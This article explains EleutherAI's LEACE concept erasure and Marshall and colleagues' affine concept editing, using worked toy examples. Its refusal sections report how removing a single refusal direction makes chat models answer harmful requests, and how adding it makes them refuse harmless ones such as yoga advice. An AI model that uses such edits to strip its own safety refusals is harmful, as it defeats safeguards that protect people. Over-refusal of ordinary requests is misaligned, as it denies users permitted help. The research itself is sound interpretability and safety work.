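# Thomas Marshall's affine concept editing and its roots in EleutherAI's LEACE

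## Concepts as directions in a language model's activations

Affine concept editing (ACE) controls how strongly a language model shows a behaviour by changing the numbers inside the model while it runs. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) introduced the method in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* and tried it on refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline certain requests. Much of the algebra had appeared the year before, in work on a different problem. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) gave an exact formula, called least-squares concept erasure, for removing a concept such as gender from a network's internal numbers while disturbing everything else as little as possible. Both papers came largely from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that builds and studies open language models, and both treat a concept as a direction in the space of a model's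 internal numbers.

### Activations, class means and their difference

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. An activation, written v, is the list the network computes for one token at one layer. A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, and in large models d is in the thousands.

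In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds to the activation rather than replacing it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. The vector for a token starts as a fixed embedding. Each layer adds the output of an attention step, which draws on the tokens so far, and then the output of a small network that works on that one position. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the total into a score for every possible next token. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Later layers take their input only from the stream, so a change to it at one layer can affect every later layer. Modern recurrent networks, which carry a compressed state from token to token, also have a residual stream, and Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) relied on this to apply methods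 developed for transformers in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*.

Nothing in an activation announces which concepts it encodes. To locate one, researchers collect examples that show a behaviour and examples that do not, run the model on all of them, and average the activations within each group. That gives two class means, r⁺ for the examples with the behaviour and r⁻ for those without. Subtracting one from the other gives the difference in means:

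r = r⁺ − r⁻

EleutherAI writes the same vector as δ in its blog posts. Its direction is the one along which the two groups differ on average, and its length is the distance between the averages. For refusal, Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate vector for each layer and each of several token positions just after the instruction. They kept the candidate that worked best on another 32 instructions of each kind. Marshall and colleagues computed theirs at the last token of the prompt, just before the model produces the first token of its answer.

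In both cases the labels describe the prompts, with "harmful" standing in for "refused" and "harmless" for "answered". These labels match a well-behaved chat model's responses well but not perfectly. The vector r captures any average difference between the two sets, including harmfulness itself and any patterns in wording.

A small invented data set in two dimensions makes the later calculations easy to check by hand. Half of the examples show the behaviour and half do not, with

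r⁻ = (6, 2), r⁺ = (10, 2), so r = (4, 0), and the overall mean is (8, 2).

Within each class, examples have the same covariance matrix, [[1, 1], [1, 2]]. The variance is 1 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second, and the covariance of 1 means that examples high on one coordinate tend to be high on the other. The activation to edit is v = (9, 5).

In Euclidean distance, v is closer to r⁺ (squared distance 10) than to r⁻ (18). But its second coordinate is 3 above average, and under this covariance an example like this should be about 1.5 above its class mean in the first coordinate, so we would expect a first coordinate of about 7.5 without the behaviour and 11.5 with it. The actual value, 9, is closer to 7.5. The second coordinate therefore changes which class the first coordinate supports, even though the second coordinate has the same mean in both classes and contributes nothing to r.

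### Projection, and linear and affine functions

Given a direction r, any activation splits into a part along r and a part at right angles to it. The part along r is the orthogonal projection of v onto r:

proj(v) = α r, where α = (r · v) / (r · r)

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. For the toy activation, r · v = 36 and r · r = 16, so α = 2.25, the projection is (9, 0), and the remainder is (0, 5). Projecting (9, 0) returns (9, 0) again. The defining property of a projection is that doing it twice gives the same result as doing it once. Some projections, called oblique, move points at a slant instead of at right angles to the space they keep. LEACE generally uses an oblique projection.

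If r stands for a concept, it is tempting to take α as the amount of the concept present in v. Whether that works depends on a distinction that everyday usage blurs. For a fixed vector w and a fixed number b,

linear function: f(v) = w · v

affine function: f(v) = w · v + b

A linear function is always zero at the zero vector, but an affine function can add a constant that moves its zero elsewhere. The coefficient α is linear. In the toy data it equals 1.5 at r⁻ and 2.5 at r⁺, so the average example without the behaviour scores 1.5 on a scale meant to measure that behaviour. Subtracting 1.5 makes the scale affine and places its zero where the behaviour is absent, so r⁻ scores 0, r⁺ scores 1 and v scores 0.75.

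The vector r does not depend on the origin, because adding the same vector to every activation shifts both class means equally and leaves their difference unchanged. The shift does change α. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the general point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that shifting the coordinates does not change the displacement between two points. A probe, a simple predictor trained to read a concept from activations, can give the same predictions after such a shift only if it includes a constant term.

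Machine learning researchers routinely call a predictor "linear" even when it has a constant term, which obscures the distinction between linear and affine functions. The linear predictors in *LEACE* have the form b + Wx, where W is a matrix of weights and b is the constant term, so they are affine in the strict sense. A guarantee against "all linear classifiers" therefore covers affine classifiers too.

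### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that models encode concepts as directions predates chat models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its appeal to a 2013 finding by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues that the step between the word vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly the same as the step between those for "man" and "woman". In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues stated the idea in the wording that caught on: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." Lee, Canby and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the name "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

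The hypothesis does not hold for every concept. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture, and Róbert Csordás and colleagues found recurrent networks that store a token's position in concentric layers. These findings still allow the weaker claim that some concepts are directions. Lee and colleagues object that nobody can refute this claim, because its defenders can always say that it doesn't cover a given counterexample. They want researchers to state the claim for a specific concept, model, place in the network and dataset.

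They illustrate why this matters with a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were 62 to 75 per cent accurate. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the probes instead classified the piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Of these two descriptions of the same board, only the second was close to linear in the model's activations.

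Marshall and colleagues argued more narrowly that "direction" could refer to either a linear or an affine function, and that most earlier work had not settled which. The survey lists their paper among the critical discussions of the hypothesis and includes a constant term in its own formal definition.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish between two claims that people tend to confuse. The first is that a simple predictor can read a concept from the activations, and the second is that the model uses that information to produce its output. Probing alone cannot establish the second claim, so researchers have to change the activations and observe what happens.

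### Erasure and steering

Researchers edit activations with two aims. The first, concept erasure, is to make a concept unreadable from the activations. Belrose and colleagues give fairness as one motive, since a classifier that cannot detect gender or race cannot act on it. Another is interpretability, since removing a concept and observing what changes tests whether the model relied on it. They count erasure as successful when it achieves linear guardedness, meaning that no linear predictor, even one with a constant term, can predict the concept better than a fixed guess.

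In steering, the editor tries to make the model do something more, less, or to a set degree whatever the prompt, and judges the result by the text the model produces. The simplest technique, contrastive activation addition (CAA), adds a multiple of r to the activation. Directional ablation instead removes the activation's component along r.

A method can succeed at one aim and fail at the other. Adding the same vector to every activation may change the model's behaviour a great deal, but it shifts both class means equally, so a predictor needs only a new constant to read the concept as well as before. An erasure can give the two classes a common mean without settling where along r that mean should lie. The location does not affect whether the concept can be read, but it may matter a lot for the model's behaviour, and much of the difference between LEACE and ACE is in where they place the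 mean.

### Refusal as a test case

Developers train chat models to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. Refusals suit this kind of research well because nearly every chat model produces them, they are usually easy to recognise in the text, and public collections of harmful and harmless prompts provide the two classes to compare. Refusal also matters for safety, so evidence that it depends on something simple is useful even when it is unwelcome.

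Arditi and colleagues provided such evidence for 13 openly available chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a single difference-in-means vector that affected refusal. Removing the component along this vector from the residual stream made the model answer many harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused, and adding the vector made it refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. They concluded that a one-dimensional subspace mediates refusal.

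The experiments are strong evidence that this direction gives control over refusal, but weaker evidence that refusal consists of nothing else. Yao and colleagues observe that adding r depends on its length, whereas removing the component along r depends only on its direction. The conclusion drawn from both experiments is therefore stronger than either one supports alone.

Later studies have found more structure than a single refusal direction. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety across languages, reviews two of them. Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, each able to mediate refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a model can still represent a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed the refusal. Their finding bears directly on methods that label prompts by harmfulness and call the difference in activations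 a refusal direction.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals over missing abilities and unclear requests. Each category had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang and Miehling (2026) found that one dimension is enough to steer refusals that come from safety training, and that several different directions work about equally well. For refusal in general contexts, even five dimensions were too few. These results suggest that a method that sets the level of refusal along a single direction can work for safety refusals, even though other directions would also work.

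### The order of the work

LEACE came first, in June 2023. Nora Belrose and David Schneider-Joseph wrote it with Shauli Ravfogel, Ryan Cotterell, Edward Raff and Stella Biderman. ML Anthology's index of Belrose's publications lists it under that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Its central theorem ties linear guardedness to equal class means, which is why r matters in the later work.

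EleutherAI then extended the theory in a series of blog posts. In a post on the difference in means, it argued that r is the safest direction in which to push activations when nobody knows exactly which direction the model uses. That post probably dates from around December 2023, because it mentions Mallen and Belrose's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2 December 2023) as recent. In the next post, EleutherAI derived a smaller edit for cases where the label of every example is known, and in a later one it dropped the requirement that the edit be affine.

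Thomas Marshall joined this line of work in April 2024 with a paper on recurrent networks that he wrote with Gonçalo Paulo and Belrose. They tested whether CAA and two other techniques developed for transformers also work on the recurrent architectures Mamba and RWKV, and found that they mostly do. They tried to steer seven behaviours, including refusal, and an RWKV network from the project was also used in the ACE experiments.

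Arditi and colleagues published their account of refusal in June 2024, and the ACE paper followed in November. Marshall listed EleutherAI and Manifold Research as his affiliations on the ACE paper, while Adam Scherlis and Belrose listed only EleutherAI. Belrose is the only person who worked on both LEACE and ACE.

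## Erasing a concept with LEACE

### Linear guardedness

Let x be an activation drawn from a data set and Z its label, 1 for examples that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest. A linear predictor predicts Z by computing b + Wx, with weights W and a constant b, and a loss function scores the prediction. The theory covers every convex loss, meaning that the loss of an average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, are both convex.

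Formally, linear guardedness means that under every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A constant guess can still use the base rate, such as always predicting 0.7 when 70 per cent of the examples are refusals. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) gave an earlier formal definition, based on cross-entropy, in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues extended the definition to all convex losses and proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation.

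One direction of the proof shows that if all the classes share the same mean μ, no linear predictor beats the best constant guess. The loss is convex, so by Jensen's inequality, a predictor's average loss within a class is at least the loss of its average guess there. The predictor is affine, with weights W and bias b, so its average guess is b + Wμ in every class. Its average loss is therefore at least that of guessing b + Wμ every time.

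For the converse, suppose a constant guess is already optimal under cross-entropy. Then no small change to W, starting from zero, can reduce the loss, so the gradient with respect to W must be zero there. With two classes and p = P(Z = 1), that gradient is the average of (p − Z)x, which is minus the covariance between x and Z. Because μ = p r⁺ + (1 − p) r⁻, the covariance has a simple form:

Cov(x, Z) = p(r⁺ − μ) = p(1 − p) r

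The covariance is zero only if r is zero, which means the classes have the same mean. Equal means, zero covariance and linear guardedness are therefore equivalent. In the toy data, p is ½ and r is (4, 0), so the covariance is (1, 0). With more than two classes, the covariances form a matrix, Σ_xZ, with one column per class. EleutherAI showed that each column is a multiple of the difference between that class's mean and the mean of all the other data.

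The guarantee covers only convex losses, which excludes accuracy and ranking scores. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that some linear scores may still rank examples better than chance after the class means are equal. A linear classifier trained to the optimum in the usual way will nonetheless output a constant on the data used to fit the eraser. On new data the means will be only approximately equal, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

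### From the condition to the formula

An affine edit replaces x with Px + b, where P is a matrix and b is now a vector that the editor chooses. Adding a constant leaves a covariance unchanged, and P simply multiplies it:

Cov(Px + b, Z) = P Σ_xZ

The edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when this product is zero. For a binary concept, P must send the difference in means to the zero vector (Pr = 0). The choice of b does not affect the guarantee.

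Many matrices satisfy this condition. The zero matrix does, but it destroys everything else in the activation as well. LEACE chooses the edit with the smallest mean squared distance between the old and new activations:

LEACE(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) Q Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations together, and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the columns of Σ^(−1/2) Σ_xZ. If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place. The same edit is optimal for every distance that comes from an inner product, so there is no need to choose one that suits the network.

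For the toy data, the total covariance is the within-class covariance plus the spread between the two means, ¼ r rᵀ, which adds 4 to the top-left entry. That gives Σ = [[5, 1], [1, 2]]. The formula then takes the activation v = (9, 5) through five steps:

1. Centre it by subtracting the mean (8, 2), which gives (1, 3).
2. Whiten it by multiplying by Σ^(−1/2). In whitened coordinates the data have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. The point becomes roughly (0.18, 2.13).
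3. Project it onto the whitened copy of r, which gives (−0.23, 0.05).
4. Unwhiten the result by multiplying by Σ^(1/2), which gives (−0.5, 0).
5. Subtract that from the original activation, which gives (9.5, 5).

With a binary concept, Q projects onto a single vector and most of the whitening cancels:

LEACE(x) = x − r [rᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / (rᵀΣ⁻¹r)

The fraction is −1/8 for v, so the edit adds r/8, or (0.5, 0), as before. The fraction is 1/2 for r⁺ and −1/2 for r⁻, so the edit moves both class means to (8, 2).

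This version shows more clearly that LEACE moves every activation along r but sets the distance by measuring the activation along Σ⁻¹r. In the toy data, Σ⁻¹r points along (2, −1), where the minus sign corrects for the correlation between the coordinates. Because v has a high second coordinate, it fits the class without the behaviour slightly better, so LEACE moves it towards r⁺.

### Why the best projection is oblique

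For any point, LEACE replaces the first coordinate, which carries the concept, with 8 + 0.5(x₂ − 2), where x₂ is the second coordinate. This is the best linear prediction of the first coordinate from the second.

An orthogonal projection that keeps the overall mean would set the first coordinate to 8 for every point. This also erases the concept, but the mean squared change is 5, the full variance of the first coordinate. With LEACE, the change is 4.5, because the second coordinate predicts part of that variance.

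LEACE moves each point in the direction of r onto a line that slopes with the data. Applying the edit a second time changes nothing, so it is a projection, but generally an oblique one. It is orthogonal only in special cases, such as when the coordinates of the toy data are uncorrelated. Earlier researchers had assumed that an eraser should be orthogonal, because an orthogonal projection takes each point to the nearest point of a given space. But the condition Pr = 0 specifies only the direction P must remove, so the editor can also choose the space where the points land.

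The bias term keeps the overall mean in place. The best choice is b = μ − Pμ, which is (7, 0) in the toy data. Any other choice increases the mean squared change by the squared distance the mean moves. Without the bias, LEACE's mean squared change would rise from 4.5 to 53.5. Directional ablation, which is the orthogonal projection without a bias, has a mean squared change of 69, compared with 5 for the same projection with the bias.

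Whether a smaller edit helps depends on how the activations are used next. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that if someone trains a new linear classifier on the erased activations without regularisation, all projections that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions. The choice between an oblique and an orthogonal projection matters when the rest of the model stays frozen, as it does in most interpretability work.

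Even then, the smallest edit is not always the least harmful. Holstege and colleagues built a variant called SPLICE that also preserves the covariance between the activations and a second label. They tested it on how Llama 2 7B chooses between "he" and "she" after the name of a profession, trying to remove stereotypes while keeping facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. Before any edit, each one-unit increase on their scale of factual gender multiplied the odds of "he" by 15.7. The figure was 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE, so LEACE lost some of the factual signal and SPLICE exaggerated it. Both methods greatly reduced the effect of stereotypes.

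*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that any linear map that erases one feature and keeps a similar one intact must stretch some vectors. If the two feature directions have cosine ρ, it must stretch them by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is about 2.3 at ρ = 0.9.

### INLP, mean projection and SAL

The standard method before LEACE was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects the activations so that this classifier no longer separates them by concept, trains another classifier on what remains, and repeats. On a set of word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100 to 49.3 per cent. On biographies encoded by the language model BERT, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers, and accuracy at predicting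 the subject's profession fell from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent.

One round of INLP is not enough on the toy data. A least-squares classifier uses the direction (2, −1) to predict the concept, so INLP removes that direction instead of r, and the class means remain (0.8, 1.6) apart. A second round is therefore necessary, but it leaves nothing because the data had only two dimensions. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved something similar under simplified conditions. A classifier may rely on features that merely correlate with the concept, even when the concept's own features would give perfect accuracy. Projecting out that classifier's direction damages useful features in the first round, later rounds cannot repair them, and enough rounds can destroy all the information in the representation.

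Two methods from 2022 avoided the repeated training. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Pantea Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed mean projection, which uses a single orthogonal projection to remove the direction of the difference in means. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen proposed spectral attribute removal (SAL), which finds the directions in which activations covary most with the label and projects those out. The two methods are identical for a binary concept. Both work because they make the cross-covariance zero (PΣ_xZ = 0), provided that SAL removes enough directions. Neither adjusts for correlations between features, so both usually change the activations more than they need to.

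### What the 2023 experiments found

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the same kind of biographies, again encoded by BERT. After erasure, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. They also measured the gap in true-positive rates, which is the difference in how often the classifier correctly identifies the profession of men and of women who do the same job. Summarised across professions, the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

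The gap did not disappear, and refitting the profession classifier on the erased vectors brought it back up to 0.158, though accuracy rose to 78.1 per cent. Work by He and colleagues helps to explain why the gap remained. Men and women are unevenly spread across professions, so even if they had the same mean activation within each profession, their overall means would usually differ. LEACE makes the overall means equal, so it has to leave a difference inside some professions or else erase the linear signal for profession too. He and colleagues proved this for binary tasks and attributes. They also tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, and the erased attribute still leaked within groups in all four image models they tried. Their variant, TC-LEACE, equalises the means separately within each group.

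Belrose and colleagues tested how much BERT relies on part of speech (noun, verb and so on) by erasing it from one layer at a time and measuring how much worse the model became at filling in missing words. INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, yet a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, after which no linear classifier could do so. Erasure did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. Because INLP also removed so much other information, the damage it did is weak evidence of how much BERT relies on part of speech in particular.

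The LEACE paper also introduced concept scrubbing, which erases a concept at every layer. Erasing it only once may not be enough, because later layers can recover it from what remains. Fitting all the erasers on the original model isn't safe either, because an edit at one layer changes the activations that reach the next. Scrubbing therefore fits LEACE at the first layer, applies it, runs the edited activations through to the second layer, fits LEACE there, and so on.

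Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from seven language models and measured how well each one predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). As a control, they removed random directions, the same number as for part of speech. Four of the models show the range of results:

| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
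| Random erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Word-piece frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions had almost no effect, so the models clearly depend on directions that carry part-of-speech information. It is harder to tell how heavily they depend on part of speech itself. With SAL, every model did worse than a baseline that uses only the frequency of each token. These models had lost far more than part-of-speech information, so SAL alone would have led researchers to overestimate the effect. But three of the four Pythia models also fell below the baseline with LEACE, so the LEACE figures may be too high as well.

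Scrubbing also exposed a drawback of oblique projections, which, unlike orthogonal ones, can lengthen a vector. At certain layers of some models, the activations grew until the computation failed. The remedy was to blend LEACE's matrix with SAL's whenever the total variance rose. Both matrices send the cross-covariance to zero, so any blend of them does too.

Researchers still use these tools. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) scrubbed syntax from a small transformer to test whether it relied on sentence structure to handle new combinations of familiar phrases. For one type of sentence, they had isolated a part of the network that was over 90 per cent accurate. Removing either of two kinds of syntactic information cut its accuracy to almost zero in three of four cases. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of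 model behaviour, treats LEACE as the state of the art in concept erasure.

### Erasing a concept when the label is known

LEACE needs labels while someone is fitting it, but not afterwards. Oracle LEACE, EleutherAI's smaller edit for known labels, needs the label of every activation it changes. It predicts x from Z by ordinary least squares, subtracts the prediction, and adds back the overall mean. For a binary concept this reduces to a shift along r:

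x + (P(Z = 1) − Z) r

With balanced classes, the edit subtracts half of r from every example with the behaviour and adds half of r to every example without it. In the toy data, (9, 5) becomes (7, 5) if its label is 1 and (11, 5) if its label is 0. The mean squared change is 4, compared with 4.5 for LEACE.

EleutherAI warns that this edit can make the concept easier to extract by nonlinear means. Suppose an activation is a single number, always 0 or 1, and equals 1 in 40 per cent of the examples without the behaviour and 60 per cent of those with it. Nobody could use it to guess the label correctly more than 60 per cent of the time. Oracle LEACE adds 0.1 to the first group and subtracts 0.1 from the second, giving both a mean of 0.5. But the first group now contains only the values 0.1 and 1.1, and the second only −0.1 and 0.9, so anyone who knows which values belong to which group can identify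 every label.

The problem arises because the edit depends on Z. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data were often better at extracting the concept than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI therefore recommends Oracle LEACE mainly for frozen models, which cannot learn to exploit this dependence. Ordinary LEACE avoids the problem because its output depends only on x, so it cannot contain more information about Z than x does.

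EleutherAI later derived free-form LEACE, which makes the smallest edit of any function of x, including nonlinear ones, but requires a good estimate of the probability of each label given x. In the toy data, the size of its edit must lie between 4 and 4.5. All three versions leave the overall mean of the activations unchanged, since moving it would make the edit larger without hiding the concept any better.

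## From erasing a concept to setting its level

Erasing a concept does not always produce the behaviour a developer wants. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) give the example of toxicity in *Representation Surgery*. A model that can no longer tell toxic text from harmless text may produce toxic text more often. To prevent that, the developer has to move the activations towards the harmless class, which means choosing a direction and a distance.

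### The safest direction to push

Suppose the model reads a concept from its activation v with a linear readout, w · v + b. Adding a vector of fixed length to v then changes the readout most when the vector points along w. But nobody knows w, and the model's concept may match our labels only roughly. For example, it might track whether a request sounds aggressive rather than whether it is harmful.

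In EleutherAI's post on the difference in means, Belrose therefore looked for the direction that is safest across every readout the model could plausibly be using. The main assumption is that this readout predicts our labels better than the best constant guess. The loss must also be convex, and raising the readout must never increase the loss on an example that shows the behaviour or reduce it on one that doesn't. Cross-entropy meets both conditions.

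It follows that w · r is positive. Suppose instead that it is zero or negative, so the average readout is no higher for examples with the behaviour than for those without. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each readout with its class average cannot increase the loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average cannot increase it either, because no example with the behaviour gets a lower value and no example without it gets a higher one. The readout is now constant, so the original did no better than a constant guess, which contradicts the assumption.

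Conversely, any w for which w · r is positive will beat a constant guess once we rescale it and choose a suitable b. The possible readouts therefore fill the half of the space on r's side. Only a push along r raises all of them, because a push in any other direction lowers at least one.

In the toy data, r points along the first coordinate, so the possible readouts are those that give the first coordinate positive weight. The best least-squares classifier uses the direction (2, −1), but pushing in that direction can lower a possible readout. If the model's readout has weights (1, 3), a push of (2, −1) lowers it by 1, while a push of (2, 0), along r, raises it by 2.

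This guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size, and a readout almost at right angles to r will barely respond. The guarantee also assumes a linear readout, but the layers that process the activation are nonlinear. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering with a difference in means fails when a concept is present in the activations but encoded nonlinearly, so that r does not line up with the model's output matrix. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares r, which is an average, with the differences between individual pairs of training examples. If those differences point in many directions, r approximates most of them poorly and steers less reliably.

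Belrose's theorem does not specify how far to shift the activations. Singh and colleagues proved that, among affine edits that change only one class and move its mean to the other's, a shift by the whole of r makes the smallest mean squared change. Oracle LEACE also shifts activations along r, but it moves both classes part of the way. Both edits require each activation's label, which is usually unavailable while a model is running.

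### Adding r or removing it

Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Nina Rimsky and colleagues described in 2023, needs no labels at run time because it applies the same shift to every activation:

v′ = v + αr

Here α is a setting that the editor chooses, rather than a measurement of v.

Marshall and colleagues object that CAA doesn't account for how much of the behaviour is already present. At α = 1, the average harmless prompt moves from r⁻ to r⁺, while the average harmful prompt, already at r⁺, moves the same distance past it. At α = 0 nothing changes, so the model still refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones.

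Directional ablation removes the component along r:

v′ = v − proj(v)

Ablation sets every activation's component along r to zero. This treats the zero vector as the point where the behaviour is absent, even though typical activations are often far from it and the normal level of a behaviour need not be "none". Ablation erases the concept linearly, but it may leave the activation at a point the later layers cannot use meaningfully.

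Arditi and colleagues restored refusal after ablation by adding the refusal vector r. This lets an editor turn the behaviour on, but its level is still measured from the zero vector.

### Deriving affine concept editing

Marshall and colleagues wanted a steering method whose setting determines the degree of the behaviour regardless of the prompt, with 1 producing the behaviour and 0 producing its absence. They call such a method standardized. They do not consider standardization desirable in every case. A developer who only wants to make a behaviour somewhat more likely may prefer a method that leaves the prompt some influence.

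Their derivation starts from an edit that removes the component along r and puts back a chosen amount, measured from a reference point v₀:

v′ = v − proj(v) + proj(v₀) + αr

CAA and ablation each use some of these terms. The editor still has to choose the reference point and the length of r, and ACE settles both by requiring the edited activations to have mean r⁻ at α = 0 and mean r⁺ at α = 1. Since v − proj(v) has no component along r, projecting these two conditions onto r leaves

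proj(v₀) = proj(r⁻)

proj(v₀) + r = proj(r⁺)

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives r = r⁺ − r⁻. The vector must therefore have its full length. Substituting proj(r⁻) for proj(v₀) gives ACE:

v′ = v − proj(v) + proj(r⁻) + αr

These equations set only the component along r. This is enough for the data used to compute the class means, because r⁺ and r⁻ differ only along r, so the edited mean equals the target. Other activations may have a different average in the remaining directions, which ACE does not correct. This could matter because Marshall and colleagues computed the means at the last token of the prompt but applied the edit at every token.

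The table compares the methods on the toy data. It shows how each method changes the activation (9, 5) and a second one, (5, 5), and gives the mean squared change over the whole data set.

| Edit | (9, 5) becomes | (5, 5) becomes | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, α = 1 | (13, 5) | (9, 5) | 16 |
| Directional ablation | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | 69 |
| Ablation, then adding r | (4, 5) | (4, 5) | 21 |
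| ACE, α = 0 | (6, 5) | (6, 5) | 9 |
| ACE, α = ½ | (8, 5) | (8, 5) | 5 |
| ACE, α = 1 | (10, 5) | (10, 5) | 9 |
| LEACE | (9.5, 5) | (9.5, 5) | 4.5 |

CAA preserves the gap between the two activations, so the result depends on where each one started. Ablation closes the gap but moves both to a first coordinate of 0, far from the class means at 6 and 10. Adding r afterwards brings them only to 4, still below the mean of 6 for examples without the behaviour. ACE moves both to either 6 or 10, whichever the editor chooses.

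Ablation and ACE at α = 0 differ only by proj(r⁻), which is the same for every activation. In the toy data this term is (6, 0), and ablation is equivalent to ACE at α = −1.5. In a model where r⁻ is nearly at right angles to r, the term is close to zero and the two edits are practically the same. Ablation can therefore work well in some models and badly in others, even if all of them represent refusal along a single direction.

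### ACE and LEACE term by term

The ACE paper does not set its formula beside LEACE's, but the relationship follows from the algebra. For a binary concept, the two edits are

LEACE(v) = v − r [rᵀΣ⁻¹(v − μ)] / (rᵀΣ⁻¹r)

ACE(v) = v − r [rᵀ(v − r⁻)] / (rᵀr) + αr

Both move activations only along r. At any fixed α, ACE also satisfies *LEACE*'s condition for linear guardedness on the fitting data, because it gives both classes the same mean, r⁻ + αr. The guarantee fails if α varies with the label. For example, setting α to 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones would write the label into the activations. CAA never satisfies the condition, since it doesn't change the distance between the class means.

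LEACE and ACE measure the component along r differently. LEACE corrects for correlations with the other coordinates, so the edited activations still vary along r. This variation does not help a linear predictor recover the label, but if the level of refusal in later layers depends on the component along r, prompts will still differ in how strongly they trigger refusal. ACE measures the component orthogonally and gives every activation the same value along r, which suits standardization better but discards some variation that LEACE would keep. In preliminary tests by Marshall and colleagues, LEACE did not improve standardization and often made the results worse.

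They also use different reference points. LEACE keeps the overall mean, which depends on the mix of examples. If 90 per cent of them were refusals, LEACE would centre the edited activations close to r⁺. ACE measures from r⁻, which does not depend on the mix. On ACE's scale, the overall mean is at α = p, where p is the share of examples with the behaviour. With balanced classes, ACE at α = ½ is therefore the orthogonal eraser that keeps the overall mean.

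The anchor matters because the methods have different aims. LEACE looks for the smallest change, and ACE for a chosen level. For the toy data, ACE's mean squared change is

5 + 16(α − ½)²

This is smallest at α = ½, halfway between the classes, where the edit removes the differences between prompts without turning the behaviour on or off. Moving to either end of the scale adds 4. ACE is easier to fit, however, because it needs only two averages, while LEACE also needs a covariance matrix with d² entries.

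### MidSteer and switching between concepts

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., May 2026) connected steering and erasure more formally by proving that directional ablation, the standard way to remove a concept by steering, is a special case of LEACE. The proof assumes that the activations have a mean of zero and an identity covariance matrix, meaning every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated. Whitening then changes nothing and the bias term disappears, so the LEACE formula reduces to v − proj(v).

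Ordinary activations do not meet these assumptions, so ablation lacks both the bias and the correction for correlations. Even when they hold, ablation does not set the behaviour to "absent". If the overall mean is zero and the classes are balanced, the zero vector is halfway between the class means along r, so ablation is the same as ACE at α = ½.

Gaintseva and colleagues then extended the theory to replacing one concept with another. Where LEACE makes the covariance between activations and label zero, their method LEACE-Switch reverses its sign:

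Cov(f(X), Z) = −Cov(X, Z)

Among the affine edits that satisfy this condition, the one with the smallest mean squared change applies LEACE's correction twice:

LEACE-Switch(v) = v − 2 Σ^(1/2) Q Σ^(−1/2) (v − μ)

Σ and Q are the same matrices as in LEACE. In the toy data, this edit swaps the two class means and moves (9, 5) to (10, 5).

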